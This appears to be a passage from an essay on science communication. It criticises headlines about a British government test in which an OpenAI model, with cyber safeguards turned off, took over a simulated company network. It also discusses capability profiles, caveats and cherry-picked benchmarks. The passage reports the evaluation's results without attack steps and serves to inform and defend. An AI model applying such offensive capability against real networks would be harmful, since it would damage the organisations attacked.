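News of the Zero Energy result spread mainly through headlines. The most misleading may be Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which translates roughly as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it".

| In the headline | In the test |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off |
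| British security | A simulated company network that AISI built for the test |
| In 5 hours | The fastest of 12 runs; the median took 15.4 hours |
| Months of building | The time AISI needed to make the test, not the time a human attacker would need to pass it |

The five hours appeared in many other headlines. Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) credits "models" with a time that only one model reached, in a single run. The fastest time is also a poor summary because it depends on how many runs the testers make. With 100 runs instead of 12, it would probably have been even shorter, with no change in the model. The article quotes AISI's "a floor, not a ceiling" and mentions real AI-assisted attacks on European institutions, but it doesn't mention that the safeguards were off.

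A fair version can still be news:

> **OpenAI model takes over simulated company network in all 12 tries, with safeguards off**
>
> GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and no human help. It started from a foothold inside the network, which no security team was defending. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the newest models could well break into some real company networks, and urges organisations to strengthen their defences now.

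This headline has 15 words, four more than the Polish one. It drops the contrast between five hours and several months, which was never a real comparison, and adds the 12 successes out of 12. Those are more alarming than one fast run because they show that the attack did not depend on luck.

### A reply about the mugs

In conversation, nobody wants a lecture on item response theory. Suppose a friend has shown a chatbot a photo of some coffee mugs, got the wrong number, and concluded that the talk of AI hackers is nonsense: "It can't even count the mugs." A short reply might be:

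> "True, and the next version may get them wrong too. Miscounting things in pictures is one of the most common mistakes these models make. But hacking is mostly reading and writing code, and they're far better at that. In a British government test, a new OpenAI model with its safety blocks off took over a practice company network in all twelve attempts. The model had a head start and nobody was fighting back, so the test doesn't prove that it could rob your bank. It's still a good idea to install your updates, and to avoid using the model for stocktaking."

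The reply begins by agreeing, because the failure is real and a doubter has good reason to distrust anyone who explains it away. Answering "you must have used the old version" would be risky, because the newest model might make the same mistake. The reply then explains why the two tasks differ and gives a result unrelated to mugs.

It would be the wrong reply to a friend who wanted to count stock from photographs. For that purpose, the miscounted mugs are direct evidence and the cyber result is irrelevant. The friend should try the model on 50 photographs of their own shelves before relying on it.

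### Complexity, caveats and incentives

One objection to profiles is that they are too complicated for the public. Morris and colleagues, who want developers to put them in system cards, admit that the information may confuse users and call for research on how to present it. Until somebody does that research, the objection partly stands. But a developer could begin with two sentences, one on what the model does best and one on what it still gets wrong, and link to the full profile, much as a weather forecast shows a picture of a cloud before the detailed data. Morris and colleagues also suggest that a model could warn users when they ask for something it is bad at, so that they learn about a weakness when they need to.

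The second objection is that caveats bury warnings. If an official statement lists six conditions before it reaches the danger, people may conclude that there is none. The National Cyber Security Centre's response to Zero Energy avoids this. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026) reports that the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, judged it possible and even likely that the latest models could break into some British organisations' networks, given the level of security the centre usually sees. The centre then told organisations to redo risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and fix newly found flaws within hours.

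Haigh's claim covers only some networks and stops short of certainty, but it is clearly not reassuring. It suggests that reports should put first the caveats that would change what the reader does. A company deciding whether to install its updates needs to know that the safeguards were off and how long that will matter, but not that one of AISI's runs ended early. The centre expects freely downloadable models, which AISI puts four to six months behind the best, to have similar abilities in 2027, when attackers will be able to remove any safeguards. Without that date, the caveat about safeguards would make the danger seem smaller than it is.

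The third objection is that developers gain from publicising their models' best results, so they have little reason to adopt reporting that gives equal space to failures. OpenAI led its launch post for GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. The software company noze points to less flattering results for the same model: last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, third on an index of coding agents, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

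Choosing the best results after the fact can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and their scores on 20 benchmarks differ only by chance. The largest difference in the new model's favour will still average about 1.9 standard deviations, which looks impressive if reported alone. GPT-6 Astra's gains are far too large and consistent to be explained this way, but readers of a launch post can't tell whether a reported gain is real or a chance result picked from many.

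For dangerous skills, though, people need to know a model's peak performance. An attacker will use a model for what it does best, and an average that includes its mistakes with mugs would hide the threat. But a company may also report peaks for usefulness, when a customer who depends on every answer needs the failure rate. Developers could meet both needs by committing to a fixed list of tests before each launch, including a test of easy questions, and publishing every result. They are unlikely to do so unless customers or governments demand it. Outside testers such as AISI can supply some of these results, but they rely on developers for early access and for versions without safeguards.
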